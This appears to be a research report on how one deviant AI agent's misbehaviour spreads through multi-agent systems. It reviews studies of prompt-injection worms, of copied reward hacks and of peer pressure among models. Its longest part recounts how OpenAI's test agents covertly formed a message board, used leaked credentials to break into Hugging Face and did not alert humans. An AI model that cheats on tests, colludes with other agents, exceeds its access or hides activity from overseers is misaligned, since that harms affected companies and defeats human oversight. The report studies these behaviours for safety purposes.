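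Vetoes can also make groups do too little. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member can block an action, as in the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can block most resolutions. If each of a thousand agents could veto any change to a company's software, and each wrongly objected to one good change in 1,000, independent objections would block 63 per cent of all good changes. Giving every agent a veto is a poor way to handle customer replies. It may be acceptable for deleting a database, because people can reconsider a mistaken veto the next day but may not be able to undo a mistaken deletion.

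### What puts a task in one class or the other

An agent's privileges, meaning what its accounts and tools allow it to do, largely determine whether harms add up or one run decides the outcome. Brooks points out that a landowner on the island who builds a dyke around their whole plot no longer depends on the neighbours, so the weakest-link rule stops applying. Likewise, if each of the thousand agents could delete only its own customer's records, one misbehaving agent would destroy a thousandth of the data. Each of OpenAI's Dots has only its own user's passwords, so the harm from separate bad runs mostly adds up.

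Whether harm can be reversed depends as much on the kind of harm as on the system. If an agent deletes a database that has a working backup from an hour ago, the operator loses an hour's data and has some repair work to do. The backup doesn't help if an agent publishes the customers' medical histories. An agent that can read the database but not change it is therefore low-stakes for deletion but may still be high-stakes for privacy.

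Small harms add up for as long as a fault goes uncorrected. If a fleet makes 1,000 runs an hour and one in 1,000 causes a $200 loss, an operator who finds and corrects the fault within an hour loses about $200, while one who takes 30 days loses about $144,000. If a faulty update makes every run go wrong, the loss is $200,000 in the first hour. A task in which each mistake does little harm can therefore become high-stakes if many copies make the same mistake faster than anyone can respond.

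The spread of possible losses matters too. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to make up for their size. Suppose a thousand incidents have the following costs:

| Cost of each incident | Number of incidents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 900 | $90,000 |
| $10,000 | 90 | $900,000 |
| $1 million | 9 | $9 million |
| $100 million | 1 | $100 million |

The typical incident costs $100, the average is about $110,000, and the largest one accounts for 91 per cent of the total. An investigator who examined a hundred incidents at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the largest. About 35 per cent of the time, the sample would contain nothing above $10,000 and would average around $1,000, less than a hundredth of the true figure. The true average reflects the danger, but small samples usually underestimate it by a wide margin.

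Growth makes this worse. In the table, incidents that cost a hundred times as much are a tenth as common. If that pattern continued, ten times as many incidents would typically raise the largest loss a hundredfold, to $10 billion, whereas if losses were roughly equal in size, the total would rise only tenfold. Published incidents involving AI agents don't show whether real losses follow this pattern, because there are too few of them and their costs are usually not reported.

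No pattern of this kind can continue forever, because an agent cannot destroy more than it can reach. But it may be able to reach more than the operator intended. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, Astra used a secret key it had taken from a running service. An operator who counted only the keys it gave its agents would have missed that one.

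## Can one deviant agent change what the others do?

An agent may also do harm beyond its own reach by influencing other agents. If it has no permission to delete a database, it may be able to get an agent that does have permission to delete it. This can happen in four main ways:

- Hidden instructions. A model receives its orders and its working material in the same context, so it can mistake a sentence in a web page or a message for an order. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection.
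- Shared memory and files. One agent's notes can affect others long after its run has ended. The effect is strongest if the notes feed into the system prompt, because the next agent then reads them as its own standing instructions.
- Persuasion and roles. An agent can argue for a course of action. If its job is to plan work for others, it may not even need to argue.
- Example. An agent may copy what it sees others do, although nobody asked it to.

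The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents used exploits others had posted on a message board used by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### When deviance spreads and when it dies out

The simplest model of spread is a branching process, which also describes the early days of an epidemic. Suppose each deviant agent converts R others on average. If R is below 1, each generation of deviants tends to be smaller than the last, and one deviant leads to an expected total of 1 / (1 − R) deviants, including itself. That is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the generations tend to grow, but the spread can still end early by chance, for example if the first deviant converts nobody.

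Let q be the chance that the spread from one seed dies out. If the seed converts k agents, all k of their branches must die out too, which has probability q^k. If k follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent and individually unlikely events, averaging q^k over all values of k gives

q = e^(R(q − 1)).

When R is at most 1, the only solution is q = 1, so the spread always dies out. When R is above 1, there are two solutions, and q is the smaller one.

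An outbreak is a spread that does not die out by luck, and so continues until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. In n runs with a per-run rate of p, the expected number of seeds is np, and a fraction 1 − q of them start outbreaks. The chance of at least one outbreak is therefore

1 − e^(−np(1 − q)).

| R | Chance q that one seed dies out | Chance of an outbreak, 0.1 expected seeds | 1 expected seed | 10 expected seeds |
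|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 1.7% | 16% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 7.7% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 9.0% | 61% | 99.99% |

If an operator expects ten seeds and R is 1.5, making seeds ten times rarer lowers the chance of an outbreak from 99.7 to 44 per cent. Reducing R to 0.9 instead lowers that chance to zero, although the ten seeds would still lead to about a hundred deviants in total.

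The chance that the spread dies out depends on the Poisson assumption. Suppose each deviant writes to a file that usually goes unread, so that it converts twenty agents one time in ten and none otherwise. R is still 2, but the spread from one seed dies out about 92 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent.

### Messages that copy themselves

Early experiments showed how fast a deliberate attack could spread. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. The researchers put one specially altered image into one agent's memory, and the number of infected agents grew exponentially until almost all were infected and behaving harmfully. It takes only twenty doublings to get from one agent to a million. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari used text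 instructions that copied themselves from agent to agent. They proposed marking messages that come from other agents, which greatly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

Defences have since improved. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system. Four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent.

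In some of the early attacks, the system's memory stored text and images exactly, so the attacker did not have to persuade the agents of anything. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents would adopt an idea and choose to pass it on. They had a language model write many versions of a message, kept the ones that spread best and repeated the process. In one experiment, two agents briefly exchanged messages, then the program wiped their contexts and left only their files. Agents that had saved the message in the file that feeds their system prompt infected the next agent in 55 per cent of attempts. Those that had saved it elsewhere succeeded in only 17 per cent, mostly because they never brought it up.

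R is the number of agents that a deviant meets multiplied by the chance of converting each one. If that chance is 55 per cent, two meetings would bring R above 1, while at 17 per cent it would take six. But these messages had been through a long selection for contagiousness, so an ordinary deviant would probably be much less persuasive.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the messages that told agents to take a particular action, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to make messages spread this way but no evidence that any had been very successful.

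### Copying a colleague's cheat

Deviance can also spread without an attacker or a persuasive message. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was wrong, so only code that cheated could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

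Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid had usually planted the cheat, but in one experiment the teams produced the first cheats themselves.

Other models differed widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

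Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that the record also gives them a method that works on a problem where every honest attempt fails. The second explanation would explain why agents copied rejected cheats.

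Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheaters among the other 191 agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, while on a second problem none of them cheated. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but 11 per cent of 191 is about 21 agents, so most of the first cheating must have started elsewhere. One possible cause is seeing honest agents fail, which raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent in a separate experiment.

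In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) taught small models how automatic tests can be fooled, then rewarded them for passing tests. During this training the models learned to cheat. The researchers then had these deviants work with ordinary models. The table shows how often the ordinary models used a known cheat when the deviant was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

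| Ordinary model | Saw ten of the deviant's solutions | The same, retrying after failure | Shared a memory with it | Followed its plans, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | – |
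| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

The retry column covers only tasks on which the first attempt failed. A model can be susceptible to one route but not another. Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever copied the deviant's code but often carried out its plans, and GPT-5.5 seemed almost unaffected until its own solutions failed. Low rates do not always mean good intentions, because a weak model may be unable to reproduce the trick. Unlike Vaid's agents, these models had no explicit instruction against cheating, so the high rates are somewhat less damning.

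Hu and colleagues also derive a version of R for their setting. Suppose a small share x of the solutions that pass the tests are cheats, and each new agent sees k of these solutions. It then sees a cheat about kx of the time and copies it with probability θ. If agents who see no cheats pass the tests with probability u, the next generation's share of cheats is about kxθ / u, so

R = kθ / u.

With k = 5 and θ = 10 per cent, R is about 0.6 if honest agents solve 80 per cent of the tasks and 2.5 if they solve 20 per cent. Cheating spreads most easily on tasks that honest agents usually fail, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

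The researchers tested this by passing solutions down a chain of six agents. Only the first agent saw the original deviant's work. With the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains, and in one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it became more common. Agents in that chain also added comments justifying the cheat, which grew more persuasive at each step. Another model, Qwen3-235B, cheated on 15.6 per cent of tasks after seeing ten of the original deviant's solutions and on 87.1 per cent after seeing ten from the sixth agent. The cheating rate measured at the first step can therefore underestimate the rate at later steps.

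### When one example is not enough

A branching process assumes that a single deviant can convert someone. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described threshold models, in which people join only once enough others have. In his best-known example, a hundred people stand in a square. One will riot alone, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All hundred end up rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter had needed two, only the first person would riot. Two crowds with almost the same dispositions can therefore behave very differently, and their average disposition is not enough to predict how many people will riot.

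Misbehaviour that starts rarely and independently is much less likely to spread if agents join in only after seeing more than one deviant. Suppose a million agents each watch six others, each has a one-in-a-million chance of deviating unprompted, and each joins in only if it sees at least two deviants. The chance that at least one agent deviates unprompted is 63 per cent, but the chance that at least one agent sees two such deviants is only about 1.5 in 100,000. A shared flaw or trigger would weaken this protection, because it could make several neighbours deviate at once.

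One example seemed to be enough for Vaid's agents. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the first accepted cheat raised the rate by 41 percentage points, and two more raised it by only another 10.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. In their game, two agents at a time each chose a letter, gaining points if the letters matched and losing them if not. Agents remembered only their last few rounds, and groups of 24 soon agreed on one letter. The researchers then took groups that already agreed on a letter and added a minority that always chose a different one. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the convention.

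With language models, the share of committed agents needed to change a group's letter ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The lowest figure came from groups of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, where 2 per cent is a single agent. Some groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned their letter for one that the model favoured without any committed minority, which shows that a majority's habit can be fragile. But the choice of letter was arbitrary and the agents earned points for matching, whereas an agent that has to break a rule to conform has a reason to resist.

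Group size can also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction could strengthen, create or override a model's biases, and that the effect did not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Results from a test with ten agents may therefore not hold for a deployment of a thousand.

### Giving way to a wrong answer

Agents can also abandon a correct judgement because others disagree. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models classify short texts and answer yes-or-no questions. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's answer and explanation and had it answer again. They scored its shift towards the other model's answer from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a complete shift), and most pairs scored above 0.5.

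How far a listener was swayed depended more on which model it was than on which model was speaking, and small models could sway much larger ones. Models that always gave the same answer when alone were often among the easiest to sway, so consistency in solitary tests is no evidence that an agent will keep its answer in a group. In 7 to 15 per cent of cases on average, depending on the task, the exchange instead strengthened the listener's preference for its own answer.

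*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) suggests that agents are more open to bad advice than to good, which would make discussion less helpful. Models answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. They were more easily swayed from a right answer than from a wrong one. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of models did better when members followed a majority whose answer was better than their own, but following a worse majority once could cancel the gain.

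These are honest mistakes, and an agent that defers to others about whether a sentence is sarcastic might still refuse to delete a customer's records. The results matter most where agents check one another, because a checker that defers to the agent it is checking provides little protection.

### Cascades without converts

One agent's deviance can also cause widespread harm without making any other agent deviate. If an agent enters false prices in a shared table, a hundred honest agents may place bad orders, which may mislead others in turn. The risk factors listed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) include network effects, such as errors that spread between connected agents, and destabilising dynamics, in which agents keep reacting to one another's reactions. The peace research institute SIPRI adds that dependencies between agents would make the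 knock-on effects of a cyberattack harder to predict.

Training agents to resist bad influence would not prevent this kind of cascade, because each agent is already doing its job properly with the information it has.

### What limits the spread

Forgetting is one of the main limits on how much one agent's misbehaviour influences others. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they were still in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. An operator that starts a new context for each task therefore prevents much of the influence, unless agents can write to files that later agents treat as instructions.

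Messages also change as agents retell them. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, an ideology often became blander after several retellings, even while agents kept passing on what remained. Agents with work to do often failed to pass a message on. When the researchers built an imitation of Moltbook, they failed to find a text message that spread well there, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and partly because other posts drowned the message out.

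Agents can also correct one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one unlabelled cheat, but only 12 did so if an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. When the warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, however, 82 per cent of agents still cheated. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's own standing instructions made it almost completely immune to their messages, and some of these agents even persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its files. *You Only Align Once* (2026) explores using a few seed agents to spread cooperative behaviour through a group.

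Finally, spread requires contact, and many agents today work for one user and never communicate with another agent. This protection may weaken, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will interact much more as they take on work in shared codebases and markets. If a deviant has a 5 per cent chance of converting each agent it meets, increasing its contacts from ten to forty raises R, the average number of agents it converts, from 0.5 to 2.

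### Copies of one model

Copies of one model will probably react alike to a message, whether they accept it or resist it. An average value of R can hide this. Suppose one kind of deviant message in ten converts five agents each time and the other nine kinds convert nobody. The average R is 0.5, which seems safe, but about one deviant message in ten would start an outbreak.

Uniform resistance is an advantage because an operator can test a message on a few copies and learn how the others will react. But such a test can miss a low conversion rate. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, yet by the rule of three its conversion rate could still be as high as about 3.6 per cent. If a hundred agents read each cheat, it could convert up to about 3.6 of them on average, giving an R of 3.6.

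Mixing different models does not reliably stop one agent from influencing the others. Laustsen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B was 17 to 79 per cent less open to influence from other models than from copies of itself, while Llama-70B was 13 to 27 per cent more open to it. Labels may matter too, since *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that a model's tendency to follow a wrong majority depends on which group the other agents seem to belong to. A message that works on one model often fails on another, so a mixed group is less likely to be swayed all at once, but more likely to include at least one model that the message can sway. That one model could do harm if it has access to a database, for example.

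## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Because nobody had planned this as an experiment, it is unusually good evidence on whether a few deviant agents can lead many others.

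Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' messages, their actions and the reasoning text they wrote before acting. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack, the events that led up to it and the training of the models involved.

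### From tens of thousands of agents to 700

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must retrieve a hidden string of text using only a specified flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks, roughly 30 to 40 per cent by the creators' estimate, are impossible because the specified flaw gives no way to reach the string. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model.

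About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. Each agent worked in a separate sealed environment, but all could fetch software packages from the same internal server. Agents discovered that they could leave text there for others to read, and they used the server as a message board.

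| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched on ExploitGym tasks | Tens of thousands |
| Took part in the main message board, 8 to 13 July | About 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | 533 |
| Joined the attack, out of those 533 | Over 90% |

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. If it was 30,000, 4 per cent of them used the board and 2.3 per cent joined the attack. At least 480 of the attackers came from the group of 533, so roughly 200 others must have reached the board shortly before or during the attack.

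### How the attack grew

Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents on the shared server and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by six hours the total had grown to 1,953 messages from 76 agents.

Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that gave the right answer to any task, according to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title as the full report. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected.

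About ten hours after the board's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes, and this successor began assigning work to other agents. Those assignments, and others that followed from them, eventually involved hundreds of agents.

The founder had also asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, where it had found a restricted dataset that might be useful. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues mention two credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. Early the next morning, 38148c found a way to obtain private data from a Hugging Face server, and another agent confirmed that the method worked and shared it.

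Until then, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack. Within hours, the share rose to over 90 per cent as hundreds of agents dropped other projects. That afternoon, another agent managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, they had run commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

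### Evidence that a few agents led

Individual agents made the decisive discoveries. The founder's message started the main board, and agent 38148c found both the credentials and the first way in. The founder does not seem to have recognised its own influence, since in its reasoning text it took the replies as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

The successor was one of 1,200 agents, but while it was active it sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

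Some agents even gave up their own chances of success because others asked them to. The group wanted to run experiments that would probably make any agent that ran them fail its task. The successor appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent then seems to have gone ahead. This is a clear case of recruitment, because the second agent's message apparently changed what the first one did.

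Assignments explain much less of the attack on Hugging Face itself. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or computing resources | 66 |
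| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Three-quarters of these agents therefore showed no sign of following an assignment when they joined. They read on the board about an opening and saw a use for it. The successor was not one of the attack's main coordinators, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look for a connection to their own test found nothing.

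### Evidence that others would have done the same

Other agents had set up a message board on a different part of the same server about five hours before the founder posted its request. The founder did not know about them. The founder's board became far more popular, but agents would have been exchanging messages on 8 July even without it.

Agents also invented some of the board's conventions more than once. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt, and this time the practice spread.

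OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on the shared server asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents began to find such notes and write their own. Agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on two days that month, but OpenAI found no link to the July attack. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the server and erased every message on it. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the following afternoon, because the model had picked up the habit in training.

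The events of 12 July are a rough test of how much the attack depended on its leaders. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents collecting more credentials that afternoon and downloading private code early on 13 July, by which time another agent had taken on a coordinating role. The attack clearly could continue without the original leaders, but nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to losing them, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment.

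### Rare discovery and common willingness

Both sets of evidence make sense if we separate discovery from willingness. Discovery means finding a channel or a way into a system without help. Willingness is how often agents use an opening once they know about it. Only a handful of agents made the important discoveries, but nearly all the others on the board were willing to use them.

Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of discovering a way into some outside system, and that 90 per cent of agents would use one if they knew of it. If the agents cannot communicate, about two of them will attack. If 500 of them share a message board where they hear of any discovery, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of the 20,000 makes one, and about 450 of the 500 will then attack. A developer who tested 1,000 isolated agents beforehand would have about a 91 per cent chance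 of seeing no attack, even though about 900 of those agents would have attacked if they had known of a way in.

With the same numbers, if the agent that made the discovery had never run, the other 19,999 would still have had an 86 per cent chance of making it. If each agent's chance of discovery were one in a million instead, the others would have had only a 2 per cent chance, and the outcome would have depended on that one agent.

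The evidence suggests the higher kind of rate for the message board, since agents had repeatedly created boards from May onwards. The rate for finding a way into Hugging Face is much less certain. Other agents found further ways in on the same day, but they already knew that one attempt had worked. In the branching model, R is in the hundreds if hundreds of agents read a single post and nearly all of them act on it. Luck can still determine whether such a post ever appears.

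The figure of over 90 per cent applies only to the 533 agents, which had already spent hours on a board devoted mainly to cheating. Most of them probably had impossible tasks. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so such a task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with a task they could solve honestly might have been much less willing to attack anyone.

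Almost all of the 480 agents that joined the attack ran on the same weights, had similar tasks and read the same messages, so their decisions to join were not independent.

Seeing others take part may also have made agents more willing. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it." The jump from 20 to over 90 per cent after the first success resembles Vaid's finding that agents readily copied a cheat that had been accepted. Giving copies working alone the same opportunity would measure the influence of peers, but Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

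### How much restraint the agents showed

The agents generally knew they were not supposed to attack Hugging Face. In the transcripts the investigators checked for this, agents often stated that the activity was unintended, and none concluded that it was part of the task. Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that noticed that another agent was probably uploading harmful datasets, called this malicious and decided not to take part at all. A second agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents did not join the attack, but some may have been busy with something else.

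In another case, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It first asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the plan was 38148c, which had found the way into Hugging Face, so an agent can evidently refuse to deceive a person while it is breaking into a company's servers.

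Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the attack, the chance of no report would be about six in a million. The copies therefore probably shared a disposition not to report.

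### How training contributed

OpenAI believes that training encouraged several of the habits that combined in the July attack. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool began to communicate through whatever shared system they could find, and training sometimes rewarded the result. An agent trained to cooperate may also have treated another agent's request on the board as a legitimate instruction.

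OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model to see how this behaviour had developed. The more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not have shared, became much more common, but the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so monitoring that rate alone would have missed the change.

Training also rewarded agents for going around obstacles. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible because files were missing or tools were faulty, and agents increasingly responded by probing the systems around them. The main model rarely gave up. Agents were more likely to use the board and join the attack when their tasks were hard. They were also more likely to use the board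 when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the way the agents were graded was probably one of the reasons for their behaviour. He and two co-authors found that an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower its grade. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reported on their analysis in October 2026.

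OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from other agents coincided. That description is reasonable in comparison with ordinary customer use, since in preliminary experiments the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they had the instructions and software that customers' agents have. But the conditions were not rare in OpenAI's research. About a fifth of the tasks may have been impossible, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages for two months. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

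OpenAI also had warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were communicating this way, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. When OpenAI replaced the server in July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

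### How far to trust the two reports

OpenAI was investigating itself, and no outsider has checked its account of the training. The independent investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of its evidence came from 7 July onwards. It left out the earlier message boards in training and later attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems. It also did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The press has since reported many other cases. According to Financiarul, Fortune counts more than 100 incidents of this general kind.

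OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the independent report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report. They were not paid, but they acknowledge that the need to keep companies willing to admit investigators influenced some of their wording. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators with the same access and independence as those who examine transport accidents.

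The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its behaviour look more innocent. The figure of 700 attackers, the reasons for joining and the small number of agents that considered reporting all depend on their classifications. In November, Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) still cited the August figures, along with the warnings about missing records and AI analysis.

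The record of what happened on the board is fairly complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and could trace 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. But OpenAI had selected the roughly 1,300 transcripts because they contained signs of the break-in or mentioned the board's location, so they contain almost no information about the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. It is therefore unclear how many of those agents would have joined the attack if they had found it, or how many faced an impossible task and kept to the rules.

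## Could a single deviant agent cause a catastrophe without help from other agents?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached goals together that none could have reached alone. Whether one agent could do as much damage, or far more, without such help depends on what counts as one agent:

- A lone run does everything itself, with the tools and accounts that it has or can obtain.
- A self-copying run starts further instances of its model, which carry on the same plan.
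- A recruiting run draws in agents that were already working on something else.

A catastrophe here means harm that a whole society would struggle to recover from, such as mass deaths or the long failure of a country's power supply, but not a company's bankruptcy. It also includes a lasting loss of control. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a United Nations panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

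Recruitment clearly can work, since it did on OpenAI's message board. It is less clear how much a run could do without it.

### What one program did in 45 minutes

Automated systems far simpler than an AI agent have caused large losses on their own. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software to send orders to the stock market. A technician had installed it on only seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated a function that Knight no longer used, and it kept buying and selling without a limit.

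According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm's system made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Automatic emails had mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and these began to malfunction too.

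Knight Capital's trading program needed only high privileges and machine speed to cause a huge loss, without any intelligence or intent. But most of the damage fell on Knight itself, and the losses stopped when staff shut the system down. The program did not hide its actions or resist being switched off, whereas a capable agent might do either.

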